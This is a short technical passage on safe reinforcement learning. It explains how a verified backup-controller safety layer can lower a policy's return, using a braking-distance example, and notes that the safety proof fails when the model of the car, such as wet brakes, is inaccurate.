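How much the layer reduces return depends on how much of the truly safe region the backup controller can cover. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the verified backup controller brakes at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres, so the layer has to intervene 15 metres earlier than the car's full braking would require. A network that could have earned extra reward by using those 15 metres loses that reward. If the best policy never comes near the edge of the invariant set, the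 layer doesn't reduce return.

This moves the restriction from the policy to its backup controller, which has to be simple enough to verify but doesn't have to achieve a high return. A small tree or a linear formula may be enough. The backup controller does need an accurate state estimate and a correct model at every step. If the brakes in the example are wet and slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and the proof no longer applies.
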